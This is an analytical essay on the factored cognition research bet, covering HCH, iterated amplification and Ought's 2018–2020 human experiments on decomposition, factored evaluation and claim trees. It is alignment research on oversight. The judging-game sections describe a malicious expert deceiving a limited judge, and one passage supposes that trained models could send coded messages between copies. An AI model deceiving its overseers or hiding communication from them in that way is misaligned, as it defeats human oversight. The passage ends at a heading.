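# What Decomposition Experiments Imply for the Factored Cognition Research Bet

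## The factored cognition bet and the separate claims it rests on

Factored cognition means solving a hard cognitive task by splitting it into small, mostly self-contained tasks for workers who lack the full context. It matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, because several proposals for supervising very capable systems depend on it. The non-profit Ought tested it on people between 2018 and 2020 and got mixed results.

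Ought's *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment about a person who has 15 minutes and a computer. That person can look up facts and do calculations, but has no time to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. In the next step, the person can hand out up to 100 tasks to assistants who are copies of them, equally able and motivated. Each assistant also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that the answer comes back at once. Every assistant then gets 100 assistants of their own, and so on down. The first layer adds 25 hours of work, the second 2,500 and the third 250,000, which is more than a century of full-time employment. Yet nobody in this tree of assistants thinks about anything for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a tree could do, and which tasks it could not do however many layers it had.

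Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose approach Ought was testing, described the limiting case in 2016. He imagined a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would answer it if they had the machine. He called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". If A₀ is the person alone and Aₙ₊₁ is the person with free use of Aₙ, then HCH is the ideal that the sequence approaches as n grows. Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to specify precisely what a person would conclude on full reflection, though he acknowledged that it had many problems.

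### From HCH to a training method

Nobody can run HCH, because even if each person asks only two subquestions, a tree a hundred layers deep needs about 10³⁰ workers. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a scheme for approximating the tree with machine learning. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried a first version of it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

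A human expert H receives a question, asks copies of the model X subquestions, and uses their answers to compose a reply. Christiano and colleagues call this team Amplifyᴴ(X). They train X to predict the team's replies, then use the improved X in the team for the next round. At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone, and X learns to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. Once X can answer those questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. Each round adds roughly one layer to the tree that X approximates, so about a hundred rounds of perfect training could produce a model that does the work of those 10³⁰ workers.

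The finished model need not resemble the tree. Each round uses a single step of decomposition, and X may learn to answer a question directly, with heuristics that no worker used. Christiano and colleagues thought this was important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

Short, context-free tasks suit the scheme partly because examples of them are easier to collect. Training a model to imitate thinking requires recorded examples of thinking, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to have people deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts and record what they did. People can produce far more examples of ten minutes' work than of three years' work.

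The other attraction is that someone can inspect each step. In Ought's design, each worker had a workspace containing one question, where they could take notes, ask subquestions or reply. Only questions and answers passed between workspaces. If a different person works in each workspace, and only briefly, no hidden train of thought can build up across the tree. A bad answer at the top must then come from a sequence of visible steps. But distillation teaches the model the tree's answers, not its steps, so inspection covers the examples the model learns from but not what happens inside the model afterwards. Stuhlmüller expected that the training stage would also need adversarial tests and tools for examining the model's internals.

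### Why people stood in for models

The 2018 experiments did not test the human part of IDA. Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a graph, and a hard-coded program split the tasks in place of H. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. This was a good result for the training loop, but Christiano and colleagues wrote that it gave no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions.

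Models of the time could not fill that gap because they could not do open-ended reasoning. The model in the 2018 experiments read statements of two to eight symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of ten to thirty. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers should have people play the machines' parts. Machine learning was "too primitive" for many of the interesting tasks, and the open questions about human reasoning might only come up in realistic discussions in ordinary language. They cited Ought's project, in which teams of people split questions and reassemble answers, as work of this kind already under way.

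People fill two roles in such an experiment. The person who splits a question and combines the answers plays H, who is also a human in the real scheme, at least early in training. The people who answer the subquestions play X, which is a model in the real scheme, so the resemblance is weaker. Human contractors know different things from one another and care about more than the question in front of them, whereas copies of a model share the same knowledge and their trainers can direct them solely at the task. However, a human X in 2018 reasoned far better than any machine Ought could have used.

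### Five claims

Some tasks plainly decompose, such as long multiplication or roughly estimating an unknown quantity from bounds on its components. Human organisations also often outperform individuals, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out in defence of IDA. The factored cognition hypothesis makes the much stronger claim that decomposition can handle nearly all the cognitive tasks that matter, using a tolerable amount of resources. Alignment requires something close to this strong version. If a safe method cannot do original research, for example, developers who want original research will use another method. Success on one task therefore supports the claim that some tasks decompose, but is only weak evidence for the hypothesis. A clear failure on one task would refute the claim that all tasks decompose, but not the claim that nearly all do, unless the task is typical of those that matter.

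The bet was the decision to spend money and research careers on alignment methods that work only if the hypothesis is near enough to true. It rests on five claims, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. Existence: a good decomposition exists for nearly every task that matters.
2. Discovery: workers with limited context can find it.
3. Cost: it is cheap enough for the resulting system to compete with other methods.
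4. Learning: models can learn the pieces.
5. Honesty: the whole stays honest if the parts are honest.

The claim that decompositions exist can be stated fairly exactly. An explanation of a statement s is a list of other statements s₁, …, sₙ, together with the statement that s₁, …, sₙ jointly imply s. Each of these can have an explanation of its own, and the tree ends in statements that a person can check directly. In a loose sense, decompositions exist almost trivially, because workers who pass each other notes can carry out any algorithm. The contested claim is that the steps can also be small and make sense to the person taking them. A task would be a counterexample if every possible tree contained some judgement too large for a short-term worker, such as an expert's feel for a field that nobody can put into words. Experiments on people can show that a task has a suitable tree, if a team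 succeeds, but they can't show that it has none, because a team that fails may have missed the right one.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the assumption about discovery, which is that a human given a piece of a task can identify clear smaller components of it. Its example is defending a computer network, which splits into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. Stuhlmüller considered a harder case, a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader reaches it with concepts and habits from many easier exercises. Strangers with 15 minutes each would have to build all of that explicitly, and he admitted that he did not entirely know how they would do it.

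The discovery claim would be in serious doubt if capable, practised workers with decent tools and a generous budget kept failing at tasks that one person can do alone. Human experiments can produce that result, and they are more informative about discovery than about the other four claims. But a few dozen people cannot imitate some strategies available to a very large tree, where workers could devote whole branches to deciding how to approach the problem, or simply try every option. Discovery also matters more to IDA than to debate, an oversight method in which two experts argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, because in debate an expert who already knows the answer can supply the decomposition.

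Decomposition has to meet two standards of efficiency, one during training and one for the finished system. Within a round of training, Christiano and colleagues required only that collaboration help at all. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from them. The comparison is with a single worker under the same limits, so a tree of 15-minute workers can pass this test and still do worse than an expert who has a whole afternoon. Ought was willing to accept decompositions that would take exponential time because it expected a trained model to replace the tree before anyone had to run it. The finished system has to meet the higher standard of keeping up with systems that other developers train more directly.

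A penalty that remains after training would count against the cost claim, for instance if a model needed many times the computing power to reach the same ability. In the toy tasks the penalty was modest, at about twice the computation per question and somewhat more training steps. An experiment on people can measure how many extra hours a human team needs when its members work in isolation. Those hours affect the cost of collecting examples, but the experiment cannot measure how much computing power the trained system would need.

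Experiments on people can test almost nothing about the learning claim, because people can only supply the training data. Evidence against it would come from a model that trains on plenty of recorded steps and still gets them wrong too often. Even a small error rate can do damage. If an answer depends on 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the answer is right about 37% of the time. Someone must also ensure that the training questions cover the subquestions the workers will ask.

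Ought ran into this difficulty early, in a side project called Predicting Slow Judgments. Ought researchers and collaborators at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to predict people's considered judgements from mostly quick ones. In July 2018, Ought reported that the project had taken some 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for relatively little scientific gain. The dataset itself had faults, so this result is weak evidence about whether models can learn the pieces.

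Honesty can fail even if every worker means well. A chain of locally sensible steps may lead to a conclusion that none of the workers would endorse, and shared biases may grow as answers pass up the tree. Strictly, the claim covers only trees whose parts are honest, but nobody training a model can assume that, so Christiano proposed a tougher test. An honest expert and a malicious expert answer the same question, and a judge, who is a worker with limited context, decides which answer is better. The judge asks subquestions, which the malicious expert may answer falsely, and each disputed subanswer is decided by the same kind of contest. The experiment fails if the malicious expert can corrupt the top-level answer this way.

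Human participants can produce that failure, which would be informative, but their success would be less reassuring. Irving and Askell warned that in debate, honesty may win against randomly chosen debaters but lose to ones who have practised lying. Trained models may also have ways of being dishonest that people don't, such as sending coded messages between copies of the same system.

### What Christiano and Ought hoped to learn

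In 2019 Christiano, a donor to Ought and a member of its board, explained why he funded it. Developers train a model to score well on something they can measure, and in the best case the result behaves like an expert whose pay depends on that measure. Alignment therefore needs a measure that rewards experts for revealing what they know, even when the person paying cannot tell good work from bad. Researchers can study this problem with human experts. Christiano favoured factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging someone else's answer rather than the work of producing one (factored generation). His best guess at a solution to alignment could involve training AI systems to replace the people in Ought's experiments. He wanted those experiments to work well at scale before models were powerful enough to take part, and he expected to learn enough along the way to revise the scheme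 substantially or reject it while there was still room for error.

He had a second argument that did not depend on his views about alignment. People already struggle to delegate work they cannot evaluate quickly. He was more confident that this problem was real than that he and his colleagues understood alignment correctly.

Christiano's opinion influenced other funders. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, which explains the foundation's first grant to Ought, of $525,000, lists his excitement about the plan and the foundation's trust in his judgement among the reasons for giving. Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and was making a grant to Ought himself. The case for the bet therefore relied heavily on the person who had proposed the method, as is common in a small field, and the two funders' endorsements were not independent. Open Philanthropy added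 $1,000,000 in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020, for a total of about $3.1 million.

Ought's aims were broad. In May 2018 Stuhlmüller asked whether factored cognition could match what a single person can do working over time, for essentially all important tasks, and whether very large trees could then outperform every other systematic approach to problem-solving. He proposed testing this on tasks that seemed likely to be hard for the method. One kind was the puzzle that people give up on at night and solve in the shower the next morning. Another was checking a politician's statement by weighing all the evidence explicitly, where a human fact-checker would rely partly on hunches.

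By July 2018 Ought had run only informal trials in which one person did the entire breakdown. That person remembered the whole problem while answering each part, so the trials could not show how much harder decomposition becomes when the workers are isolated from one another. Ought next planned a cheap test of this with about five participants.

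## What the human experiments of 2018 to 2020 measured

By the autumn of 2018 Ought was running two kinds of group experiment. In one, programmers worked on a problem one after another, for ten minutes each. In the other, workers tried to answer a reading question together, though each saw only a fragment of it. In 2019 Ought switched to games in which a judge had to tell an honest expert from a dishonest one, and in January 2020 it published a study in which different judges checked short written arguments piece by piece. Ought described its 2018 work as exploratory, aimed at learning how to run informative experiments. It did not expect substantial evidence for or against factored cognition for at least another few months, but some of the 2018 results are informative.

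### Relay

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with Christiano, suggested the relay game, and Ben Goldhaber ran it for Ought from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had not seen the problem or any of the work took over the notes and the code. The chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website can check automatically.

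Relay limited players' time but not their information. Every player could read the whole problem and whatever earlier players had left, so nothing forced them to decompose it. On a long problem, though, reading everything may take the full ten minutes, and then a player can only help by working on a piece that someone else has already set out. One problem about prime numbers had a clear intermediate step, writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

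In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. Twenty-five of the problems had chains of more than five people. In a slightly earlier count, Ought reported 98 people and 281 turns, about seven per problem.

The organisers estimated that one of the players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. The 40 problems got 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes each, which is about as long as one person would have needed. If relay teams were as fast as individuals, they should have solved far more than four problems.

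How much slower the teams were is harder to say, because effort was very uneven. One problem got 41 turns, or almost seven hours. The other 39 got about an hour each on average, and 15 of them got five turns or fewer. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each of the 39 got exactly an hour and that solo times were spread evenly between 20 and 90 minutes. A team as fast as one person would then have solved about 22 of them, a team that needed twice as long would have solved five or six, and a team that needed three times as long would have solved none. Some chains actually ran well over an hour, so even a team that needed three times as long could have solved a few. Relay is therefore evidence against teams being as fast as one person, but it does not rule out a moderate slowdown of two or three times.

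The relay experiment also had no control group of comparable programmers working alone on the same problems, so the 20 to 90 minutes is only an estimate. Ought reported that players varied widely in skill and that some could not have solved these problems even without the relay. Those players' turns revealed little about decomposition, so splitting the work may hurt performance less than the raw result suggests.

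The 41-person chain is the best evidence of a larger slowdown. It used 410 minutes on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, more than four and a half times the upper estimate for a solo player. The players made substantial progress but never got the answer. One line of their program handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and the program had become too large for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. But this is one problem, and other chains did much better. Players solved Prize Strings in three turns, which is half an hour at most. On A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001. Counting that as a solution would have raised the number of successes from four to five.

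Relay did better by the weaker standard used in a round of IDA training, which compares a team with a single worker under the same limits. A single worker with ten minutes should solve none of the problems that take at least 20 minutes, but the relay teams solved four.

### Reading questions in Mosaic

Relay ran alongside experiments with Mosaic, Ought's web app for splitting questions into trees. The Mosaic experiments were closer to the original idea of factored cognition because each participant saw one workspace at a time. Ought held seven one-hour sessions over two months, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In most sessions, participants had about 90 seconds per workspace.

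A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, which is at least six times as long and possibly more than 24 times. If Ought meant hours on the clock, the total labour was greater still, because several people worked in parallel. The participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted within the hour, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

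These figures are estimates from largely unfinished work on easy questions. Splitting a ten-minute task into 90-second pieces adds a lot of reading and writing to a small amount of thinking. This overhead could be proportionally smaller on a task that takes someone a week, or larger if the pieces of a harder task depend more on one another. Ought was hesitant to draw conclusions about feasibility, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the experiments had probably not yet reached the hardest part.

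Because of this overhead, even an SAT question needed hours, and participants could not finish a tree for anything more interesting. Ought therefore added "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, who directly answered the subquestions that everyone expected to decompose easily. The other participants could then spend their time on the parts where decomposition was in doubt.

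### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought stopped running factored generation experiments and started running factored evaluation ones. It illustrated the change with the task of listing all the nouns in a sentence. A participant in factored generation has to produce the list, while a participant in factored evaluation sees two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and has to decide which is better.

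The use of oracles had already brought Ought most of the way to factored evaluation. Once oracles can fill in the easy subtrees, someone has to choose which subtrees to leave for the ordinary workers. The most demanding choice comes from an adversary who wins by finding a place where decomposition fails. With an adversary choosing, an expert supplies most of the answers and an opponent challenges the weak ones, which is nearly the same as factored evaluation.

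Ought also had reasons to prefer factored evaluation to factored generation that did not depend on the size of the trees. If experts, including machine learning systems trained directly on the whole task, can already produce good answers, rebuilding those answers from small pieces is wasteful. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation only gives a model examples to copy. A model that can't copy them perfectly will make mistakes, and its trainers need a way to tell bad mistakes from harmless ones. Factored evaluation provides this, because the judge's choice can serve as the reward.

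These are good reasons for an organisation that wants a usable training method, and Ought expected deployed systems to combine generation and evaluation. But Ought switched before running an experiment large enough to answer its 2018 question, which was whether workers with little time each could match what one person does over a long period. Success at evaluation would not resolve that question, because the method starts with an expert who already knows the answer.

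### The judging games

The new experiments used Christiano's test of honesty, in which a judge chooses between an honest expert's answer and a malicious expert's. In Ought's standard version, the question might be what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thinks of an album. Both experts have read the whole review, but the judge can read at most 650 characters of it.

The judge can ask up to six questions before choosing. A different judge rules on the replies to each question in another game of the same kind, and this repeats until a judge can choose without asking any questions. The experts may lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations from the text, so every dispute should eventually come down to something a judge can see.

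In June 2019, Stuhlmüller walked through an example based on Wikipedia's article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. One answer was that the plan had fundamental problems, and the other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. A judge who knows nothing about the plan might ask for the best argument on one side and learn that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat out of pykrete. The next judge, who has to decide how strong that argument is, asks whether the builders thought the method would work at full scale. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other quotes one in which the builders doubt that anyone could make an aircraft carrier this way. A judge can choose between these two replies without knowing anything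 about the article.

The two experts had different incentives. The malicious expert won by fooling the judge into choosing an answer that was clearly wrong to anyone who had read the full article. The honest expert was told to be accurate and helpful but got no reward for winning, and Stuhlmüller said that Ought relied on people to do the right thing. The honest expert's losses could therefore be partly due to weaker motivation. Ought was deliberately strict because it wanted judges to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a malicious expert with many advantages.

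By October 2019 more than 60 people were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week, about three times the hours spent on the whole of Relay. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. It didn't report how often judges chose the honest answer, so readers can't tell whether judges were right 55% of the time or 90%.

Many games were also very slow to finish. In one extreme case, a game ran for more than two months without the judge at the top making a choice. By then it contained 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments, or between four and five per subquestion. Games can easily grow this large under the rules. If every judge uses all six questions, the first two layers contain six and 36 subquestions, for a total of 42. A third layer would add 216. An unfinished game can show that the method takes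 a lot of time and work, but not whether it leads to the right answer.

Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree to contest only one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. The number of disputes then grows in proportion to the depth of the tree instead of multiplying at every layer. This version is much closer to debate. It should give the same verdict as the full game if the experts pick the branch that decides the answer, but it cannot show what would have happened on the other branches.

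Ought also found that even skilled participants sometimes misread a text or picked the wrong answer by accident, which could let the malicious expert win even if the method was sound. If each of 42 decisions carried an independent 5% risk of error, the chance of making all of them correctly would be about 12%. Giving every decision to three people and taking a majority vote would raise that to about 74%, but would require three times as many judgments. The 5% is only an illustration, and not every mistake would reach the top of the tree, but the risk of accumulated errors is why Ought began giving the same subtask to several people.

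### Claim trees

In one strategy that came out of the games, the experts wrote out a complete argument in advance, in a fixed format, so the judges only had to check it. The study Ought published in January 2020 worked in much the same way. It is the only one of these experiments with published accuracy figures.

An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. In either case, the expert then built the best available argument for the claim, in the form of a claim tree. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.

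Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0 the judges saw the bare claim. At depth 1 they saw the claim with supporting and opposing quotations. At depth 2 the argument had several steps, and each judge saw only one step. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Others estimated how likely the root claim was, assuming all its subclaims were true. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. The depth-2 trees had about four steps each, and at least four people judged every step.

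To turn these judgments into a verdict, Ought first combined the judges' probabilities for each step by taking a percentile. If four judges put the probability of a claim at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives most of the influence to the sceptics. Ought then treated the step as valid if the combined probability was above a threshold.

Under what Ought called a weakest-link rule, a tree passed only if every step was judged valid. If q₁, …, qₖ are the combined estimates for the k steps of a tree and t is the threshold, the verdict is "true" when the smallest q is greater than t. The rule suits a cautious overseer because one visibly bad step is enough to reject a bad argument. But good arguments also fail easily. If judges passed each sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument with four steps would survive only about two times in three.

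Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. For each depth, Ought searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Total | Accuracy |
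|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 59% | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 51 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 69% | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 51 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 23% | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 49 | 0.69 |

Accuracy seems to rise steadily with depth, but only the gain from depth 1 to depth 2 could show that splitting an argument among several workers helps. A depth-1 tree has only one step, so nobody is combining the work of judges who saw different parts of an argument. The gain from depth 0 to depth 1 shows, as expected, that people judge a claim about a review better when they can read some relevant quotations.

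That gain is tiny. The totals in the table differ because the results for depths 0 and 1 cover 51 trees, although Ought said it had restricted the analysis to 49. The method got 33 of 51 trees right at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. The two extra trees at depth 1 are one true claim and one false one. Without them, depth 1 would have scored 31 to 33 out of 49, depending on how many of the two it had judged correctly. Depth 2 was therefore ahead by one to three trees, after using four and a half times as many judgments.

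With so few trees, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The 95% confidence intervals, about 51% to 76% for depth 1 and 55% to 80% for depth 2, largely overlap. Ought acknowledged that its results show no significant difference between the depths. Depth 2 also had some advantages, because the experts had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best, and judges assessing a root claim at depth 2 could see somewhat more text than judges at depth 1.

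The figures overstate performance because Ought chose each percentile and threshold from thousands of combinations after seeing the data, then measured performance on the same trees. Some combinations will fit the chance features of a particular set of 49 trees, and the search tends to pick those. At depth 0, for example, the judges had no evidence and correctly guessed whether a claim was true in only 20 of 51 cases. The search still found a setting with perfect precision, because that setting accepted just two claims and both happened to be true.

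This problem is well known in medical diagnostic testing, where researchers have to decide which score counts as a positive result. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, warned that choosing the cutoff from the study's own data can make a test look more accurate than it is. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports the size of this error for a common depression questionnaire. The practice overstated sensitivity, the medical term for recall, by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000.

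Those figures do not carry over directly to claim trees, but Ought had only half as many cases as the smaller samples and was fitting two numbers instead of one. For comparison, recall was less than six points higher at depth 2 than at depth 1. Both depths benefited from the fitting, so some of the bias cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with chance.

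The depth-2 setting is also strange because, with seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest judgment. Each tree had about 32 judgments and passed only if all of them were above roughly 23%, so one careless or contrary judge could make a good argument fail.

Other settings that Ought might reasonably have chosen in advance did worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, it was 0.55 (27 of 49 trees), which is close to chance. (For the first of these settings, Ought's error analysis lists nine false claims that the method accepted, but its accuracy and precision figures fit only eight.) Results were sensitive to the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average judgment was above 50%,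 even where the expert thought the claim was false.

The judgments probably still carried some information about whether the root claims were true. When Ought scored each step by the 25th percentile of its judgments, the weakest step scored below 25% in nine trees with a false root claim and only one with a true root claim. A split this lopsided would occur about one time in a hundred if the judgments were unrelated to the truth. The 25% threshold was also chosen after the fact, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. But the result fits Ought's modest conclusion that judges who each see one step can distinguish some valid arguments from some invalid ones. A test with several hundred trees and settings fixed in advance could have shown whether the extra layer helps.

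### Which of the five claims the experiments reached

Relay mainly measured how many hours of human work decomposition takes. It also gave some evidence about whether people can discover good decompositions, because nobody told the players how to divide a problem. But players could read the whole problem and did not have to pass on self-contained pieces, so even repeated success would not have shown that workers without the context could find a good decomposition. The Mosaic sessions did limit workers to self-contained pieces, so they tested discovery more directly. They also measured the work required, but both tests used only questions that one person can answer in minutes.

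The judging games are the most relevant to honesty, because the malicious expert could respond to the judges' questions as they arose. The games also tested discovery, because the judges had to work out which questions to ask. This makes a failure hard to interpret, since a judge who picks the malicious answer may have asked the wrong questions or been deceived despite asking the right ones.

Claim trees separate the two by leaving the decomposition to an expert who has read the review. They test part of the honesty claim, that correct judgments about the parts lead to a correct judgment about the whole. The opposing expert could attack every step, but this is a weaker test than the games because both experts wrote everything in advance.

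Each solved problem, whether a Project Euler puzzle or an SAT question, is a positive example for the existence claim. None of these designs tested the learning claim, although Ought separately ran small trials in which the language model GPT-2 learned to split questions.

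## Forecasts made before the results, and how far a failure should move belief

How far these results should change anyone's mind depends on what they would have expected if the factored cognition hypothesis were true. If even a believer would have expected the relay teams to struggle, the fact that they did is weak evidence against the hypothesis. A supporter and a critic have each since said that they expected the failures, so it matters what each predicted, and about which experiment.

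### Predictions about the relay

Shlegeris did not predict how the game would go when he proposed it in November 2017. He called it an open question how much ten-minute turns would slow people down, and he wondered how the slowdown would change with turn length. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns sounded quite a bit easier.

He did guess which tasks would split well. He expected building the front end of an app to take less than twice as long, because that work often consists of small steps in an obvious order. He thought that no number of copies of himself, working in ten-minute turns with internet access but no translation tools, could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French well. But he admitted that this example was unfair, since the task would also take him a long time without the time limit. An hour-long task that became far harder in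 a relay would be better evidence, and he asked readers to suggest some.

For the game, he proposed the problem of finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. He was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted in a Facebook reply that a relay would be more than 50 times slower on this problem. If one person needs five hours, that means over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. Shah argued that explaining things is difficult even between two copies of the same person, and much more so between strangers. His rough model implied that a relay would never solve the problem unless one player was expert enough to do it in under ten minutes. He knew the model left out clever strategies players might develop, but he expected those to take a long time to appear.

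Shah thought a 45-minute problem was much more doable, though he was quite uncertain about the slowdown. He thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the earlier notes, work out the answer from the problem statement and explain the algorithm to later players, who would program it.

In 2022 Shah quoted this comment to show that he had anticipated the relay results. The comment only partly supports that claim. Ought's problems were closer to his easier case, for which he gave no number. Nobody tested the 50-fold prediction, because all the relay chains together came to fewer than 300 turns.

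His guess about how a relay might succeed has some support. A participant told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and a critic of the approach, that players mostly repeated each other's work until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem. Supposedly it was usually the same person. But relays also succeeded in other ways. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes players on the Prize Strings problem quickly building on each other's work. Goldhaber and Evans also wrote that they had expected the relay to be substantially slower than one person, but they published this after the results and gave no figure.

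### What Wentworth can have predicted

Wentworth's own forecast is harder to establish. He wrote in 2022 that Christiano had told him about HCH and an upcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019. He recalled finding the idea hopeless and asking Christiano what the fallback plan was for when the experiments "inevitably fail completely". He remembered Christiano answering that the plan was to go back to more foundational research.

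Wentworth went on to describe the relay as the test of the idea, but the relay ended in November 2018, so it cannot have been upcoming in the summer of 2019. By then Ought was running the judging games. After the switch to factored evaluation, Stuhlmüller wrote that Ought planned to run longer and more frequent experiments with contractors instead of volunteers, probably within a month or two. Ought ended this line of work at the end of 2019. If Wentworth has the date right, he was most likely predicting the failure of the judging games and the claim trees.

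He could also have the year wrong. In July 2018 Ought was planning its first experiments with several users, so a conversation that summer would have come before both Relay and the Mosaic sessions. But he gives the year as 2019 more than once.

The date matters because the later experiments did not fail completely. Judges of claim trees could distinguish at least some valid arguments from invalid ones. Forecasters were right if they predicted only that Ought would not get a dependable method out of these experiments, but probably wrong if they predicted that judges would learn nothing from the pieces. It is unclear from Wentworth's question to Christiano which he meant. The question is also a recollection from three years later, so it should count for less than a forecast written down at the time.

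In December 2018 Stuhlmüller, writing for Ought, was confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with a bit more practice and more total time per question. Ought switched to factored evaluation three months later and never published a test of that prediction.

Another of Ought's predictions failed. Ought had designed the judging games on the hypothesis that participants, given rules and feedback, would develop good strategies for asking questions simply by trying to win. By October 2019, it had concluded that this was not the best way to find such strategies (*What we do and why*, 2019). Many of the participants' strategies were specific to the game's rules and the Pitchfork reviews. Ought decided to have its own staff devise strategies instead and test them first on single-layer trees. The failure was a setback for one way of discovering decompositions,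 and Ought treated it as a setback.

### Why Ought chose hard tasks

In Shah's view, Ought would run tests it might well fail because it looked for tasks where success would help build a case that a system is safe, rather than tasks where failure would imply that factored cognition could not work. That would explain why Ought talked about people solving problems as hard as the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Shah did not expect a small group to manage this without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought expected it either. From early on, Ought had discussed ways to make much larger trees possible, such as automating some of the decomposition or storing answers for reuse.

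A test meant to support a safety case should use a task so hard that only a powerful and general method could do it. A test meant to refute the hypothesis should use a task so easy that any workable method ought to manage it, because failure on a very hard task is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

Shah's account fits the tasks Ought discussed better than the ones it ran. The SAT questions and relay problems were modest tasks for a method that is supposed to handle nearly everything, so failing at them is more worrying than failing at the textbook exercise. But Ought deliberately made some of its tests harder. For instance, the oracles left only the doubtful subquestions to the ordinary participants.

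### How much a failure should count

Bayes' rule makes the question of how far to update precise. Let H be the factored cognition hypothesis and F the failure of some experiment. Then

P(H | F) / P(not H | F) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(F | H) / P(F | not H)]

The left-hand side is the odds that the hypothesis is true after the failure. The first bracket is the odds before the failure. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the failure if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

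Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and thinks the experiment would fail with probability 0.99 if the hypothesis were false. The table shows how likely they should think the hypothesis is after a failure, for two values of the probability that the experiment would fail if the hypothesis were true. All the inputs are invented.

| Probability of failure if the hypothesis is true | Likelihood ratio for a failure | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
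|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 48% | 91% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 34% | 98% |

In the first row, the failure barely changes the person's confidence, because it was nearly as likely either way. In the second row, it lowers that confidence by about a third.

Most of the dispute is about the number in the first column. Shah and Wentworth could agree that the experiments would very probably fail if the hypothesis were false. The failure should count heavily, as Wentworth thinks it does, only if a working method would probably have succeeded even with a few dozen people and a few dozen hours. Shah thinks the hypothesis could be true even if no small group of people ever demonstrates it on a hard task.

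The 0.99 is also questionable. The hypothesis covers nearly all the tasks that matter, so some tasks split well even if it is false, and a team might succeed on a puzzle that happens to be one of them. If failure had probability 0.90 whether the hypothesis were true or false, it would provide no evidence.

The right numbers also depend on which claim is in question, since a failure by novices counts more against discovery than against existence.

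### Whether expecting failure protects the hypothesis

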